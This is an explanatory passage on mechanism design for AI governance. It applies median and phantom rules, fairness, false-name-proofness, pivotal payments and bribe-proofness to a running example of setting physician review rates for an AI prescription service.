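The facility-location model ends when the rule returns an outcome. Recent game-theoretic models of AI regulation cover what happens next, when developers decide whether to comply, regulators whether to enforce the rules, and users whether to trust the product.

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) gives each party two choices. Adoption is worth 4 to each party if the product is safe. The developer loses 0.5 by making the product safe and 1.5 if it is caught with an unsafe one. The regulator loses 0.5 by regulating strictly and another 0.5 by punishing a developer, but punishing also earns it a reward, *b*, from the government. In one version, an unsafe product leaves users slightly worse off than having none. If users adopt the product, the payoffs are as follows.

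| Developer | Regulator | Users' payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Strict | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Complies | Lenient | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Cheats | Strict | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 + *b* |
| Cheats | Lenient | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

If users refuse the product, they get nothing, and the other two simply lose whatever they spent on safety or enforcement.

No combination in the table is stable when *b* is above 1. A strict regulator makes the developer comply, but a regulator facing a compliant developer saves money by becoming lenient. The developer then does better by cheating, which makes strictness worthwhile again. When *b* is below 1, the regulator is always better off lenient, so the developer cheats and users refuse the product.

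Users can break this pattern by adopting only when the regulator has a reputation for strictness. A lenient regulator then gets 0 instead of 4, so it prefers to be strict and get 3.5. The developer complies, and the users get 4. This works only if enforcement doesn't reduce the regulator's payoff too much. If strict regulation reduced it by 5, the regulator would end up with −1 and would do better to let users refuse.

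Buscemi and colleagues also had language models play the three roles. In single-round games, conditional trust promoted adoption, compliance and strict regulation when the players were copies of GPT-4o, but led to low trust when they were copies of Mistral Large. Since the result depends on the model, it is weak evidence about real companies and agencies.

Conditional trust also requires users to know how the regulator behaves. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators who can spend resources to investigate developers. If they investigate and users follow their advice, a developer that cheats sells nothing, so developers do better by complying even when the regulator is lenient. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users instead learn from repeated dealings with a developer and decide how often to monitor its system.

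No one reports a peak in these models, and the facility-location model doesn't allow for a developer that ignores the outcome. Suppose we combine the two kinds of model, and compliance costs the developer 0.025 for every percentage point of review above its peak of 10%. At the median outcome of 30%, compliance costs 0.5, well below the penalty of 1.5. At 80%, it costs 1.75, so the developer would rather keep reviewing 10% and take the penalty, even if it were certain to be caught.

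If the designer let the highest report win in order to protect patients, the rule would therefore require 80% review, but the developer would carry out only 10%. A regulator that foresaw this would report just under 70%, the highest share the developer would honour. If the regulator caught only half of all violations, that limit would fall to 40%. The designer should offer the parties only shares that the regulator can enforce. The penalty is a payment, which the basic facility-location model excludes.

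A binding requirement can also change how much effort other companies make. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a general-purpose developer that builds a model and a specialist that adapts it. Each can invest in safety or decline to take part, and they share the revenue, which rises with the final safety level. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company.

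A weak minimum safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the product less safe. Suppose each company earns 1 for every unit of final safety and pays the square of the amount it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, for a final level of 1. If the specialist must bring the final level to at least 0.9, the general-purpose developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to add the full 0.9. The developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.9, while safety falls from 1 to 0.9. The specialist still makes a profit of 0.09, so it stays in the deal.

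Setting minimums for both companies can avoid this. If the first must reach 0.6 and the second 1.3, the final level is 1.3 and both earn more than they did without regulation. For a prescription service built on another company's model, the parties to the review decision should therefore consider how that company will respond, because it might spend less on preventing errors if it expects physicians to catch them.

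### Do people report honestly?

Even parties with the preferences the model assumes may not tell the truth under the median. Lying never gets a party a better outcome, but it often makes no difference, because a party far from the middle can report many different numbers without changing the median. Two laboratory experiments have compared the median with the average.

In *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible* (2018), De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues assigned students positions on a line from 0 to 20. Students in groups of 21 each voted for a number in each of 25 rounds, and earned more the closer the outcome was to their position. When the outcome was the average of the votes, a student's best strategy was to vote 0 if their position was below 10 and 20 if it was above. When the outcome was the median, it was safe for students to vote for their own position.

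In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) had groups of five divide 100 units of money among three projects. Some groups used the average of the members' proposals, and others used a "normalised" median, which takes the middle proposal for each project and scales the three numbers to add up to 100. Members voted for five rounds without knowing each other's preferences, then for three rounds knowing them. They repeated this for three different sets of preferences.

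| | De Sinopoli and colleagues | Puppe and Rollmann |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 252 | 120 |
| Exactly honest votes under the average | 8.9% | 6.2% |
| Exactly honest votes under the median | 19.6% | 19.0% |
| Votes under the average that matched the predicted strategy | 44.4% | 35.8% |

(For De Sinopoli and colleagues, the figures for the average come from the sessions in which students knew how the positions were distributed.)

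Students learned to exaggerate under the average rule. In Puppe and Rollmann's experiment, honest votes fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth when students didn't know the others' preferences. De Sinopoli and colleagues found no similar growth in honesty under the median rule, where it stayed between about 17% and 23% through all five phases of their experiment.

Many of the false votes under the median could not harm the students who cast them. Puppe and Rollmann found that only 19% of votes were honest, but 60% were best replies if everyone else was honest. Students whose vote would decide the outcome were honest more often. When they knew the others' preferences, 42% of their votes were truthful, compared with 19% for everyone else.

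Votes that each seem harmless can together change the result. In the experiment with positions from 0 to 20, the median would have been 10 in every round if students had voted honestly. Instead it varied from round to round and never settled at 10, while the average moved close to 10 as students on both sides exaggerated. This result counts against the median, but the even spread of positions helped the average because the exaggerations cancelled out.

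The budget experiment was more favourable to the median. Students earned 39.3 points per round under the normalised median and 33.3 under the average. When they knew one another's preferences, 89% of outcomes under the median were Pareto efficient, compared with 65% under the average. Puppe and Rollmann chose preferences that gave both rules the same main equilibrium, so the difference came from how students actually voted.

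For the prescription service, these results favour rules that still work when parties exaggerate. They count against the lottery for maximum cost, because its guarantee holds only if parties report honestly even when they would lose nothing by lying. If parties exaggerate, comparing a forecaster's prediction with the midpoint of their reports would also be an unreliable way to judge the forecaster.

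A manipulable rule may also be safer in practice than in theory if parties can't easily see how to cheat. In *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, Kube and Puppe (2009) studied the Borda rule, which ordinary training from human feedback can resemble. Manipulation was surprisingly rare, even among people who knew the others' preferences, but it rose significantly when they also saw the others' votes. Keeping reports secret until everyone has submitted one is therefore an easy precaution.

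Companies would probably manipulate more skilfully than students playing for about 13 euros. De Sinopoli and colleagues found that students who had taken a game theory course were more likely to vote strategically under the average rule. The normalised median also had a weakness that no student exploited, but that a developer with economists on its staff might well find. In one set of preferences, honest votes gave (12.5, 12.5, 75), but a participant who wanted (20, 20, 60) could have got that outcome by proposing (35, 35, 30).

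## Whose reports count, and for how much?

The prescription example gives the developer, the users and the regulator one report each. A designer could have chosen different parties, and under the median that choice can affect the outcome more than the choice of rule. Suppose two companies that supply the service's software also want 10% review, and each gets a report. The median of 10, 10, 10, 30 and 80 is 10. If the two extra reports go instead to medical boards that want 80%, the median is 80. If the designer keeps the original three parties but switches from the median to evenly spaced phantoms, the outcome moves only from 30 to 33.3.

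If every person counts separately, the developer and the regulator lose nearly all their influence. Suppose 1,000 users, one developer and one regulator submit reports, and the users' peaks all lie between 10 and 80. The median is then always a user's peak. If the developer withdrew, the outcome would move up to the next user's peak.

If each group submits one report, the group with the middle report determines the outcome, however few members it has. The outcome also depends on how people are grouped. Suppose two groups report 10% and 80%, and a third contains 600 users who want 20% and 400 who want 60%. The third group reports its own median, 20%, which is also the median of the three reports. If the 400 are clinics and form a separate group, the reports are 10%, 20%, 60% and 80%, and the outcome is 20% or 60%, depending on the tie-breaking convention.

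The measure of cost depends on the same choice. *Distributed Agent-Constrained Truthful Facility Location* (Deligkas, Kanellopoulos and Voudouris, 2026) averages the costs within each group and then across groups, so a small group counts as much as a large one. If all 1,000 users want 30, moving the outcome from 30 to 80 raises this measure from 23.3 to 40, but raises the sum of every person's distance from 70 to 50,070.

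### Giving a party more weight

A designer can give a party more power by counting its report several times before taking the median. The rule stays strategyproof if the number of copies is fixed in advance, because a party that misreports can still only move the median away from its peak. But a few extra copies can give a party full control. If the regulator reports 80 and its report counts three times, while the other two parties report 10 and 30, the median is 80, and it would stay at 80 whatever the other two reported.

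One reason to use copies is that parties differ in intensity, meaning how much they lose per point of distance. Suppose the regulator loses five times as much per point as the others. The weighted total loss is then 270 at the ordinary median of 30 but only 120 at 80, the outcome if the regulator's report counts five times. Shi and Xue (2025), in *Prediction-Augmented Mechanism Design for Weighted Facility Location*, report that ignoring weights can multiply the weighted total by as much as the largest weight divided by the smallest, which is five here.

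The designer needs to know the weights without asking the parties, since each party would gain by claiming a large weight. Chan and colleagues report that when weights are private, no deterministic strategyproof rule does better than one that ignores them.

Regulations.gov is the US government's site for collecting public comments on proposed federal rules. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file of several people's comments had to state how many people it represented, and the site added any number up to 999,999 to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on one proposal, whose count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a different proposal, for which the site had posted about 165,000. The agency that runs the site has since removed the question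 but has not corrected the old totals. The count influenced news coverage of how much the public cared, although it was never a vote.

A designer can use phantoms, the fixed extra reports described earlier, to favour a position instead of a party. With nine parties, the designer could put five phantoms at 100 and three at 0. The outcome is then the sixth-lowest of the parties' reports, so review can fall to a given level only if at least six of the nine want that level or less. This suits a designer who thinks too little review is more dangerous than too much, but doesn't want to favour any party.

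### A regulator that can only tighten

Some laws let a regulator demand more caution than the other parties want, but not less. A rule can give it the same power by returning

max(regulator's report, median of the other reports).

The regulator has no reason to lie. If its peak is above the others' median, an honest report gives it that peak. Otherwise, an honest report gives the median, and the regulator can't lower the outcome by reporting something else.

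The other parties can't gain by lying either. If their median is at least as high as the regulator's report, the median is the outcome. A party whose peak is below the median can only raise it by lying. A party whose peak is above can only lower it, which lowers the outcome or leaves it unchanged. Neither lie brings the outcome closer to that party's peak. If the regulator's report is higher than the median, the outcome changes only if the median rises above that report. Only parties with peaks at or below the median can raise it, and they don't want an outcome even higher than the regulator's report. Like the other strategyproof rules on a line, this one also resists coalitions, as Aziz and colleagues note.

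In the example the outcome is 80. The total cost is 120, compared with 70 under the median, and the maximum cost is 70, twice the lowest possible. The total can be much further above the minimum with more parties: if 1,001 others want 10 and the regulator wants 80, it is 1,001 times the minimum. The extra total cost arises only when the regulator demands more review than the others' median. Otherwise the outcome is also a middle report of the full list, which minimises the total.

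The designer can limit the regulator's power without losing strategyproofness. Fotakis, in *Mechanism Design without Money*, gives Moulin's general formula for rules that may treat parties differently. The designer assigns each coalition *S* a threshold α, which can't fall when the coalition gains members. The outcome is

max over all coalitions *S* of min(α of *S*, lowest report in *S*).

Each coalition can raise the outcome as far as its threshold, but not above the lowest level that any of its members wants. The tighten-only rule gives a threshold of 100 to every coalition that includes the regulator or a majority of the others, and 0 to the rest. If the threshold is instead 60 for coalitions that include the regulator but not such a majority, the outcome in the example is 60, the total cost is 100 and the maximum cost is 50. The lower threshold may also be easier to enforce, because the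 developer in the earlier compliance example would honour a 60% share.

### Groups that choose a representative point

A hospital network or patients' association may settle on one number before dealing with anyone else. *Approximate mechanism design for distributed facility location* (Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris, 2020) studies a two-step rule for groups of equal size. Each group takes the median of its members' reported peaks, and the rule then takes the median of the groups' numbers. A member can't gain by lying, because a false report can only move the group's number away from the member's peak, and the final outcome can only move in the same direction.

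This rule's total cost can be up to three times the minimum, and no strategyproof two-step rule has a lower worst-case ratio. Suppose there are 101 clinics with 101 users each. In 51 clinics, 51 users want 10% review and 50 want 80%. In the other 50 clinics, everyone wants 80%. A narrow majority of clinics therefore submits 10%, and the outcome is 10%, although only 2,601 of the 10,201 users want it. The total cost is 2.92 times what it would be at 80%. Taking the median of all the users' reports together would have given 80% and avoided this loss.

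Restricting the choice to a fixed list of options raises the best strategyproof ratio from 3 to 7. Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris show that the best ratio for a list is 3 when the rule need not be strategyproof. For a service that must choose among a few approved review shares, both the two-step procedure and the need for honest reports therefore make the worst-case ratio much worse.

A designer may care most about the worst-off group, meaning the one whose members have the largest total distance from the chosen point. For this measure, *Settling the Distortion of Distributed Facility Location* (2023) gives a rule with a ratio of 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which is the best possible for a strategyproof rule. Each group ranks its members' reports from lowest to highest and submits the one about 29% of the way up, and the rule chooses the highest submission. Taking a low number from each group partly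 offsets the effect of choosing the highest submission.

If the developer offers two versions of the service and everyone cares about both, requiring strategyproofness in the two-step procedure doesn't always worsen the best achievable ratio. Deligkas, Kanellopoulos and Voudouris study rules in which each group puts forward one member's peak and the rule then chooses two of these peaks as the versions. When each party adds up its distances from both versions, the best strategyproof ratio is again 1 + √2, and dropping strategyproofness doesn't improve it. When each party cares only about the version further from its peak, the best ratio is 4.5 with strategyproofness and 4 without.

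### Representatives with their own interests

The two-step guarantee assumes that a formula calculates each group's number, but in practice a person or an organisation usually submits it. Chan and colleagues describe a model of "strategic mediators", in which members report to a representative, who then reports to the rule, and either may lie. Each representative wants to minimise its members' total distance from the outcome, so its own peak is the members' median. If the rule takes the median of the representatives' reports, a representative has no reason to submit anything other than that peak.

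Even under a strategyproof rule, a representative whose interests differ from the members' can report a number the members don't want. Suppose a users' association receives funding from the developer and its leaders want 10% review, while its members want 30%. The leaders report 10, and the median of 10, 10 and 80 is 10. If they had reported 30, the median would have been 30. The leaders have no reason to do so, because a strategyproof rule only makes it safe for them to report what they themselves want. To prevent this, the designer can collect the members' reports directly and calculate the group's median, or the association can let its members check how it arrived at the number.

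If a representative's influence depends on how many members it reports, it can also invent or leave out members. *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms with Richer Action Spaces* (2020) studies parties that control several locations and can hide some, report some more than once, or lie about them. Suppose an association's members want 60, 70 and 70, and four other people want 10, 10, 20 and 30. The median of all seven reports is 30. If the association reports each member twice, the median rises to 60, much closer to what its members want. Counting the association as one party prevents this, but then a large association has no more influence than a small one.

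### Fair shares for groups

The median can ignore a large minority. If 51 people want no review and 49 want full review, the outcome is 0, and the 49 get the result they like least. Aziz and colleagues propose a standard called proportional fairness, under which a group's protection grows with its size and with how closely its members agree. On a scale from 0 to 100, if a group makes up a share *s* of all parties and its members' peaks span *r* points, the outcome must lie within

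100 × (1 − *s*) + *r*

points of every member's peak. In the example with 100 people, the 49 must be within 51 points of the outcome and the 51 must be within 49. Only an outcome of 49 satisfies both conditions.

The only strategyproof rule that always meets this standard has evenly spaced phantoms. If *k* of *n* parties want 100 and the rest want 0, the standard requires an outcome of 100*k*/*n*. Any phantom rule then returns its *k*th-lowest phantom, so that phantom must be at 100*k*/*n*. Repeating this argument for each *k* fixes the position of every phantom.

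Suppose 600 users want 10% review and 400 want 80%. The median is 10, while the proportional rule returns 40. The total distance rises 21%, from 28,000 to 34,000, but the distance is shared more evenly. The larger group is now 30 points from its peak instead of 0, and the smaller group is 40 points away instead of 70. Aziz and colleagues show that the welfare loss comes from requiring fairness, not from requiring honesty. No rule that gives groups with identical peaks their proportional share has a better worst-case ratio for total welfare, even if parties can manipulate it.

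A weaker standard protects only individual parties. It requires the outcome to be within 100 × (1 − 1/*n*) points of every peak, and the designer can meet it with phantoms anywhere from 100/*n* to 100 − 100/*n*. With three parties, the designer could put both phantoms at 66.7. The outcome in the prescription example would then be 66.7, so a designer can favour caution and still guarantee each party an outcome within 66.7 points of its peak.

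Proportional fairness doesn't settle who should count. If the regulator is one of 1,002 parties, its fair share is about 0.1%, and the outcome can meet the standard while being 99.9 points from the regulator's peak. A regulator's claim to influence comes from its legal duties rather than its share of the parties, so the tighten-only rule fits it better.

### False identities

A party that can submit reports under several names can create its own majority. In the prescription example, the developer could lower the median from 30 to 10 by adding two false identities that also report 10. *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money* (Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo, 2011) calls a rule false-name-proof if a party always does best by reporting its true peak once, even when it can use any number of identities.

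Very few rules meet this condition. Among deterministic rules that are Pareto efficient and treat the parties alike, Todo and colleagues prove that the only one left is MinMaxP with a fixed number in place of the prediction. (It returns that number, or the nearest report if all the reports lie on one side of it.)

A party gains nothing from extra identities under this rule. If the fixed number is 50 and the other parties report 30 and 80, the outcome is 50 whatever reports anyone adds. If they report 60 and 80, one more party can move the outcome anywhere between 50 and 60 with a single report, and further reports from that party give it no new choices. Under the proportional rule, a party can gain from extra identities. That rule returns 33.3 in the example, but if the regulator reports 80 under three names, the rule counts five parties, spaces its phantoms accordingly and returns 60.

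Protection against false identities can greatly increase total distance because the rule can't distinguish 1,000 users from one user with 1,000 accounts. Suppose 1,000 users want 30, the developer wants 10 and the regulator wants 80. With the fixed number at 50, the outcome is 50 and the total distance is 20,070, compared with 70 at the median. Todo and colleagues prove that the worst-case ratio for total distance must grow in proportion to the number of parties, even if the rule uses chance. For maximum distance, the best ratios are the same as without this protection, and the earlier lottery still works because it ignores how many parties share a view.

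Checking identities is therefore usually better than changing the rule. A designer can easily confirm that a hospital or a regulator exists, but it is harder to confirm that patients are real, especially if the developer holds the patient records. The tighten-only rule limits the damage in one direction, because false users who ask for less review can't bring the outcome below the regulator's report.

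### Fabricated public comments

False identities already cause trouble in public consultations. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its repeal of net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. An attorney general's investigation, described by Fortune (2021), found that nearly 18 million were fake. One 19-year-old submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality, and a broadband industry group paid for more than 8.5 million others.

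AI makes it easier to produce letters that look independent. In June 2025 the board of an air-quality agency in Southern California voted seven to five to reject a plan to charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI tools for writing custom letters, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times story. The agency asked a small sample of the supposed senders whether they had written the comments. Only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the letters.

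Three denials are good evidence that some letters were false, but they don't show how many were. CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people, and the agency said it had received too few replies to reach a conclusion. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI. People inside the agency thought the letters had almost certainly influenced the vote, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened a legal challenge, and almost 40 local governments opposed the plan. California lawmakers later asked the state's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

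A similar dispute arose in the summer of 2026 over a proposed federal rule that would make transgender gun buyers list their sex assigned at birth. The Advocate's *Trump's proposed anti-trans gun rule suddenly had thousands of new supporters* (2026) reports that the news site Assigned Media found signs of machine generation in 96% of the supportive comments. Comments rose from about 1,000 a day to more than 1,800 near the deadline. Despite its headline, Raw Story's *MAGA fan caught running a massive — and 'clearly fraudulent' — anti-trans bot campaign* (2026) says the person responsible may be impossible to identify.

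Agencies have a simple defence against mass letters when the copies are identical. Marcum and Haddad explain that the US Environmental Protection Agency often posts one letter to represent thousands of copies. On one water rule, it had received 121,798 comments and posted 2,095, including 47 such letters. This comes close to giving each campaign one report. But if a program words every letter differently, the agency must first work out which letters came from the same campaign.

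### How real consultations weigh the parties

In the California case, the 12 board members had one vote each and the public had none. Public comments mattered only if they changed a board member's mind. This gives an agency some protection against false identities, since a thousand letters making the same argument add no new reasons. But board members also want to know how many people object, and no fixed rule sets how much that number should count, so campaigners have good reason to inflate it.

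The European Union gave different parties different kinds of influence over its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote the code over several drafts, with comments from about a thousand participants, including AI companies, researchers and civil-society groups. The participants didn't vote on the text. Developers attended additional workshops with the experts and could decide whether to sign the published code. Meta refused to sign, whereas a party to a facility-location rule cannot refuse the outcome.

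Anthropic came closer to a formal rule in a 2023 experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, then used the results to train a model. Because the organisers recruited the participants, nobody could gain influence by opening more accounts. The voting software sorted people into groups with similar opinions, and the organisers left out principles that lacked support across the groups. This protected the smaller group from being outvoted, but a false vote could change which group a person was placed in. People outside the United States had no vote, and Anthropic still decided how to turn the results into training instructions.

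## What changes in theory once money can change hands?

The median does not depend on intensity, the amount a party loses per point of distance. In the earlier example, where the regulator loses 5 per point and the others lose 1, the total loss at the median is 2.25 times the minimum. If the regulator lost 50 per point, the ratio would be 21, and it grows without limit as the regulator's intensity rises.

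Usually only the regulator knows how intensely it cares about the outcome, and a strategyproof rule without payments can't use that information. Suppose a regulator with a peak of 80 could change the outcome by claiming a higher or lower intensity. It would always make the claim that brought the outcome closer to 80, whether or not the claim was true. Caring five times as much multiplies every loss by five, which doesn't change how the regulator ranks outcomes or lotteries over them. The rule could use a reported intensity only to choose between outcomes that the party likes equally. This is why a deterministic strategyproof rule can do no better than ignore private weights, as Zhang and Li (2014) showed in *Strategyproof mechanism design for facility location games with weighted agents*.

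Payments give a party something to give up. A regulator that loses 5 per point would pay up to 250 to move the outcome from 30 to 80, while one that loses 1 per point would pay at most 50. (Voting with a limited budget of credits relies on a similar idea.)

### Charging for the cost to others

The standard scheme charges each party the cost that its report imposes on the others. Economists call this a pivotal payment, a Clarke payment or a VCG payment, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Each party reports its peak and its intensity, and the rule picks the outcome with the lowest total reported loss. The rule then works out how well the others could have done without each party. If *L*ⱼ(*y*) is party *j*'s reported loss at *y*, and *y*\* is the outcome, party *i* pays

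Σ *L*ⱼ(*y*\*) − min over *y* of Σ *L*ⱼ(*y*),

where both sums leave out party *i*.

If the regulator's intensity is 5, the outcome is 80. The developer loses 70 and the users lose 50, for a total of 120. Without the regulator, they could have had an outcome between 10 and 30 and lost a total of 20, so the regulator pays the difference of 100. The developer and the users pay nothing, because the outcome would still be 80 if either of them had stayed silent.

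| Intensities (developer, users, regulator) | Outcome | Developer pays | Users pay | Regulator pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 5 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 5, 1, 1 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 1, 5 | 30 | 200 | 0 | 80 |

An intense developer pays only 40 for its peak because the users' peak is close to its own.

Honesty is optimal for a party that wants to minimise its own loss plus its payment. The last term of the payment depends only on the others' reports, so the party can't change it. The rest of the sum is the party's true loss plus the others' reported losses. If the party reports honestly, the rule minimises exactly this sum, so no other report can lower it, whatever the others report. For example, if the regulator's intensity is 5 and a developer of intensity 1 claims 7, the outcome falls from 80 to 10. This saves the developer 70, but the developer has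 to pay 320.

The charge works like a price that the others set. Each point above 30 costs the developer and the users 1 each, so the regulator can buy each of the 50 points from 30 to 80 for 2. A regulator with an intensity above 2 buys them all, and one with an intensity below 2 buys none. Claiming an intensity of 50 instead of 5 therefore changes neither the outcome nor the charge.

With an odd number of parties and equal intensities, the rule returns the median and nobody pays. In the last row of the table, the developer and the regulator both feel strongly, but their intensities balance, so the outcome is the ordinary median. They pay 280 in total, although the median rule would have produced the same outcome without payments.

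### A payment for the midpoint

Payments can also stop the midpoint rule, which has the lowest maximum cost, from rewarding exaggeration. Procaccia and Tennenholtz do this by charging each party the distance between the midpoint with its report and the midpoint without it. Without the developer's report, the midpoint would be 55 instead of 45, so the developer pays 10. Without the regulator's report, it would be 20, so the regulator pays 25. The users' report doesn't affect the midpoint, so they pay nothing.

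The proof needs only the triangle inequality. Let *x* be a party's peak, *m* the midpoint without that party, and *y* the outcome. The party's loss plus its payment is

|*x* − *y*| + |*y* − *m*| ≥ |*x* − *m*|.

If the party reports honestly, *y* lies between *m* and *x*, so the two sides are equal and the party cannot do better by lying. The rule can therefore use the midpoint, which lowers the approximation ratio for maximum cost from 2 to 1.

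This protection is weaker than it looks. An honest regulator loses 35 and pays 25, for a total of 60. If it reports 100, it loses 25 and pays 35, and if it reports 30, it loses 60 and pays nothing. The total is 60 each time, so the regulator has no incentive either to lie or to be honest. In the laboratory experiments on the median, many people gave false reports when lying did not leave them worse off.

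The payment also assumes that a point of distance is worth one unit of money to every party. If it were worth 5 units to the regulator, reporting 100 would cut its total from 200 to 160. If it were worth half a unit, reporting 30 would cut its total from 42.5 to 30.

No other charge solves this problem if intensities are private and can be arbitrarily high. The midpoint doesn't depend on intensity, so the charge can't either, or parties would claim whichever intensity carried the lower charge. A regulator with a high enough intensity will therefore pay whatever the rule charges for moving the midpoint from 45 to 55. Pivotal payments avoid this problem because they are used with an outcome that responds to intensity, but that outcome minimises the total loss rather than the largest one.

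### What to do with the money

The pivotal rule doesn't give the regulator's payment of 100 to the parties that lose out. Compared with the median, the developer's loss rises from 20 to 70 and the users' from 0 to 50. Splitting the payment between them would give them a reason to lie, even though it would seem fair. If the users claimed an intensity of 2 instead of 1, the outcome would still be 80, but the regulator's payment would rise to 150 and the users' half from 50 to 75.

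A refund keeps honesty optimal only if the party that receives it can't affect its size. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for training language models. For a broad class of training rules, if two payment schemes both make honesty optimal, each party's payments under the two schemes can differ only by an amount set by the other parties' reports.

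The designer could, for instance, refund each party a third of what the rule would have collected without that party. In the example, the refunds would be 16.7 for the developer, 23.3 for the users and 6.7 for the regulator, leaving 53.3 of the 100. But if all three intensities were 1, the rule would collect nothing and the refunds would still total 46.7. A designer who can't cover such deficits has to refund less and give the rest of the money to someone outside the decision.

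The theory also treats money and losses as interchangeable. It adds each party's payment to its loss and assumes that a unit of money matters as much to a patients' association as to a large company. If that assumption is false, the rule measures ability to pay as well as harm. A company that can easily afford 100 may outbid patients who would suffer more.

### Side payments

Once parties have money, they can also pay each other outside the rule. Suppose five parties have peaks at 10, 10, 30, 80 and 80, and each loses 1 for every point between its peak and the outcome. The rule picks the median, 30, and the total cost is 140. If the middle party reports 50 instead, the outcome moves to 50. The middle party loses 20, while each of the two high parties gains 20. They can pay it 15 each, and all three come out ahead. The total cost rises to 160, because the two low parties lose another 20 each.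 With larger payments, the same kind of deal works for any report up to 80, where the total cost is 190.

The median is group strategyproof, but that guarantee assumes that no money changes hands, and the middle party gains only from the money.

The two low parties could stop the deal if they knew about it. At an outcome of 50, the high parties together gain 40, so they can offer the middle party at most 40. The low parties would lose 40, so they could offer as much for an honest report, which the middle party already prefers by 20 before any payment. More generally, the median has the lowest total cost when intensities are equal, so if a deal moves the outcome away from the median, outsiders lose at least as much as the insiders gain. Such deals are dangerous when the losers don't hear about them or can't afford a counteroffer.

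In the three-party example, a side payment is pointless if all parties care equally about each point, because the regulator gains 1 for each point above 30 and the users lose 1. If the regulator instead loses 1.5 per point, it gains 75 from moving the outcome to 80. It can then pay the users 60 to report 80, which more than covers the 50 they lose. This deal raises the three parties' total loss from 95 to 120. If the regulator loses 5 per point, the same deal lowers the total from 270 to 120.

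A side payment can therefore let strength of preference affect the outcome of a rule that ignores it, but the price is too low. The regulator has to compensate only the users, at 1 per point, and can ignore the developer's loss. The pivotal rule would charge the regulator 2 per point.

### Bribe-proof rules

Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, calls a rule bribe-proof if it is strategyproof and no party can make both itself and one other party better off by paying the other to misreport. This condition is deliberately weak, because it covers only deals between two parties in which only the party that takes the bribe lies. The rule itself may include payments.

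Schummer's first example is the basic facility-location model. If the outcome can be any point in an interval and each party's loss equals the distance from its peak to the outcome, the median is bribe-proof. The party that takes the bribe loses 1 for every unit the outcome moves away from its peak, and a single briber gains at most 1 per unit. This result doesn't rule out the deal among five parties, because that deal requires two bribers.

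Schummer shows that this protection disappears if any of three things changes.

- **Intensities differ.** The regulator that loses 1.5 per point can bribe the users.
- **The list of outcomes is short.** Suppose the law allows only 0, 50 or 100, and the peaks are 0, 24 and 100. The middle party votes for 0, which is 24 points away, over 50, which is 26 away. The party at 100 can pay it 3 to vote for 50 and gain 47.
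- **Losses are smooth.** Suppose losses are squared distances. In the three-party example, moving the outcome from 30 to 31 costs the users 1 but saves the regulator 99, since its loss falls from 2,500 to 2,401.

Smooth losses are probably more realistic than exact distances for a review share, because few users would care much whether a physician reviewed 30% or 31% of prescriptions.

Schummer's main theorem is that on many sets of preferences, a bribe-proof rule must be constant, with the same outcome and payments whatever anyone reports. The theorem has three conditions. First, any allowed preference can be changed gradually into any other. Second, for any allowed preference and any outcome, there is another allowed preference under which that outcome is worth more relative to every alternative. Third, either the number of outcomes is finite or the gradual changes can be made smooth.

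Suppose a rule that chooses from a finite list of outcomes switches from one to another as one party's preferences gradually change. At the switch, that party is indifferent between the two outcomes, counting any payments, so a tiny bribe would be enough to sway it. The rule is safe from bribery only if nobody else cares which of the two it picks. When the allowed preferences are rich enough, somebody else might always care, so a rule that is safe from bribery can never switch.

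Later work sometimes states the result too broadly. *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price*, for example, summarises it as showing that only constant rules are bribe-proof, but the median is a counterexample when intensities are equal. Non-constant bribe-proof rules are still hard to find. *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions* (Mizukami, 2003) reaches the theorem's conclusion with a weaker condition on preferences and without requiring smoothness or a finite list. *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains* (Mihalák, Penna and Widmayer, 2015) gives one of the few constructions of a non-constant bribe-proof rule, but it applies only to restricted settings.

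### Collusion against pivotal payments

Adding pivotal payments to the rule makes side payments more tempting. With an intensity of 5, the regulator pays 100 for an outcome of 80. Suppose it bribes the users to report a peak of 80. The outcome stays the same, but the developer and the users now appear to disagree so widely that the regulator's preferred outcome leaves them no worse off in total. The regulator's payment therefore falls from 100 to 0. The users lose nothing by lying, so even a small bribe leaves them better off.

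The developer and the users can also work together without exchanging money. If both claim a peak of 20 and an intensity of 6, the outcome is 20. Neither pays anything, because the rule would still choose 20 if either dropped out. Each loses 10, and the regulator loses 300. With honest reports, the developer would have lost 70 and the users 50.

These schemes require the parties to know each other's preferences and trust each other. The users might take the regulator's money for a report they would have made anyway, or take it and then report honestly. Schummer describes a 1996 result by the economist Jacques Crémer that, for decisions between two outcomes, some pivotal rules withstand deals between two parties that don't know each other's preferences. Groups of three can manipulate all of them, though two members can then cheat the third.

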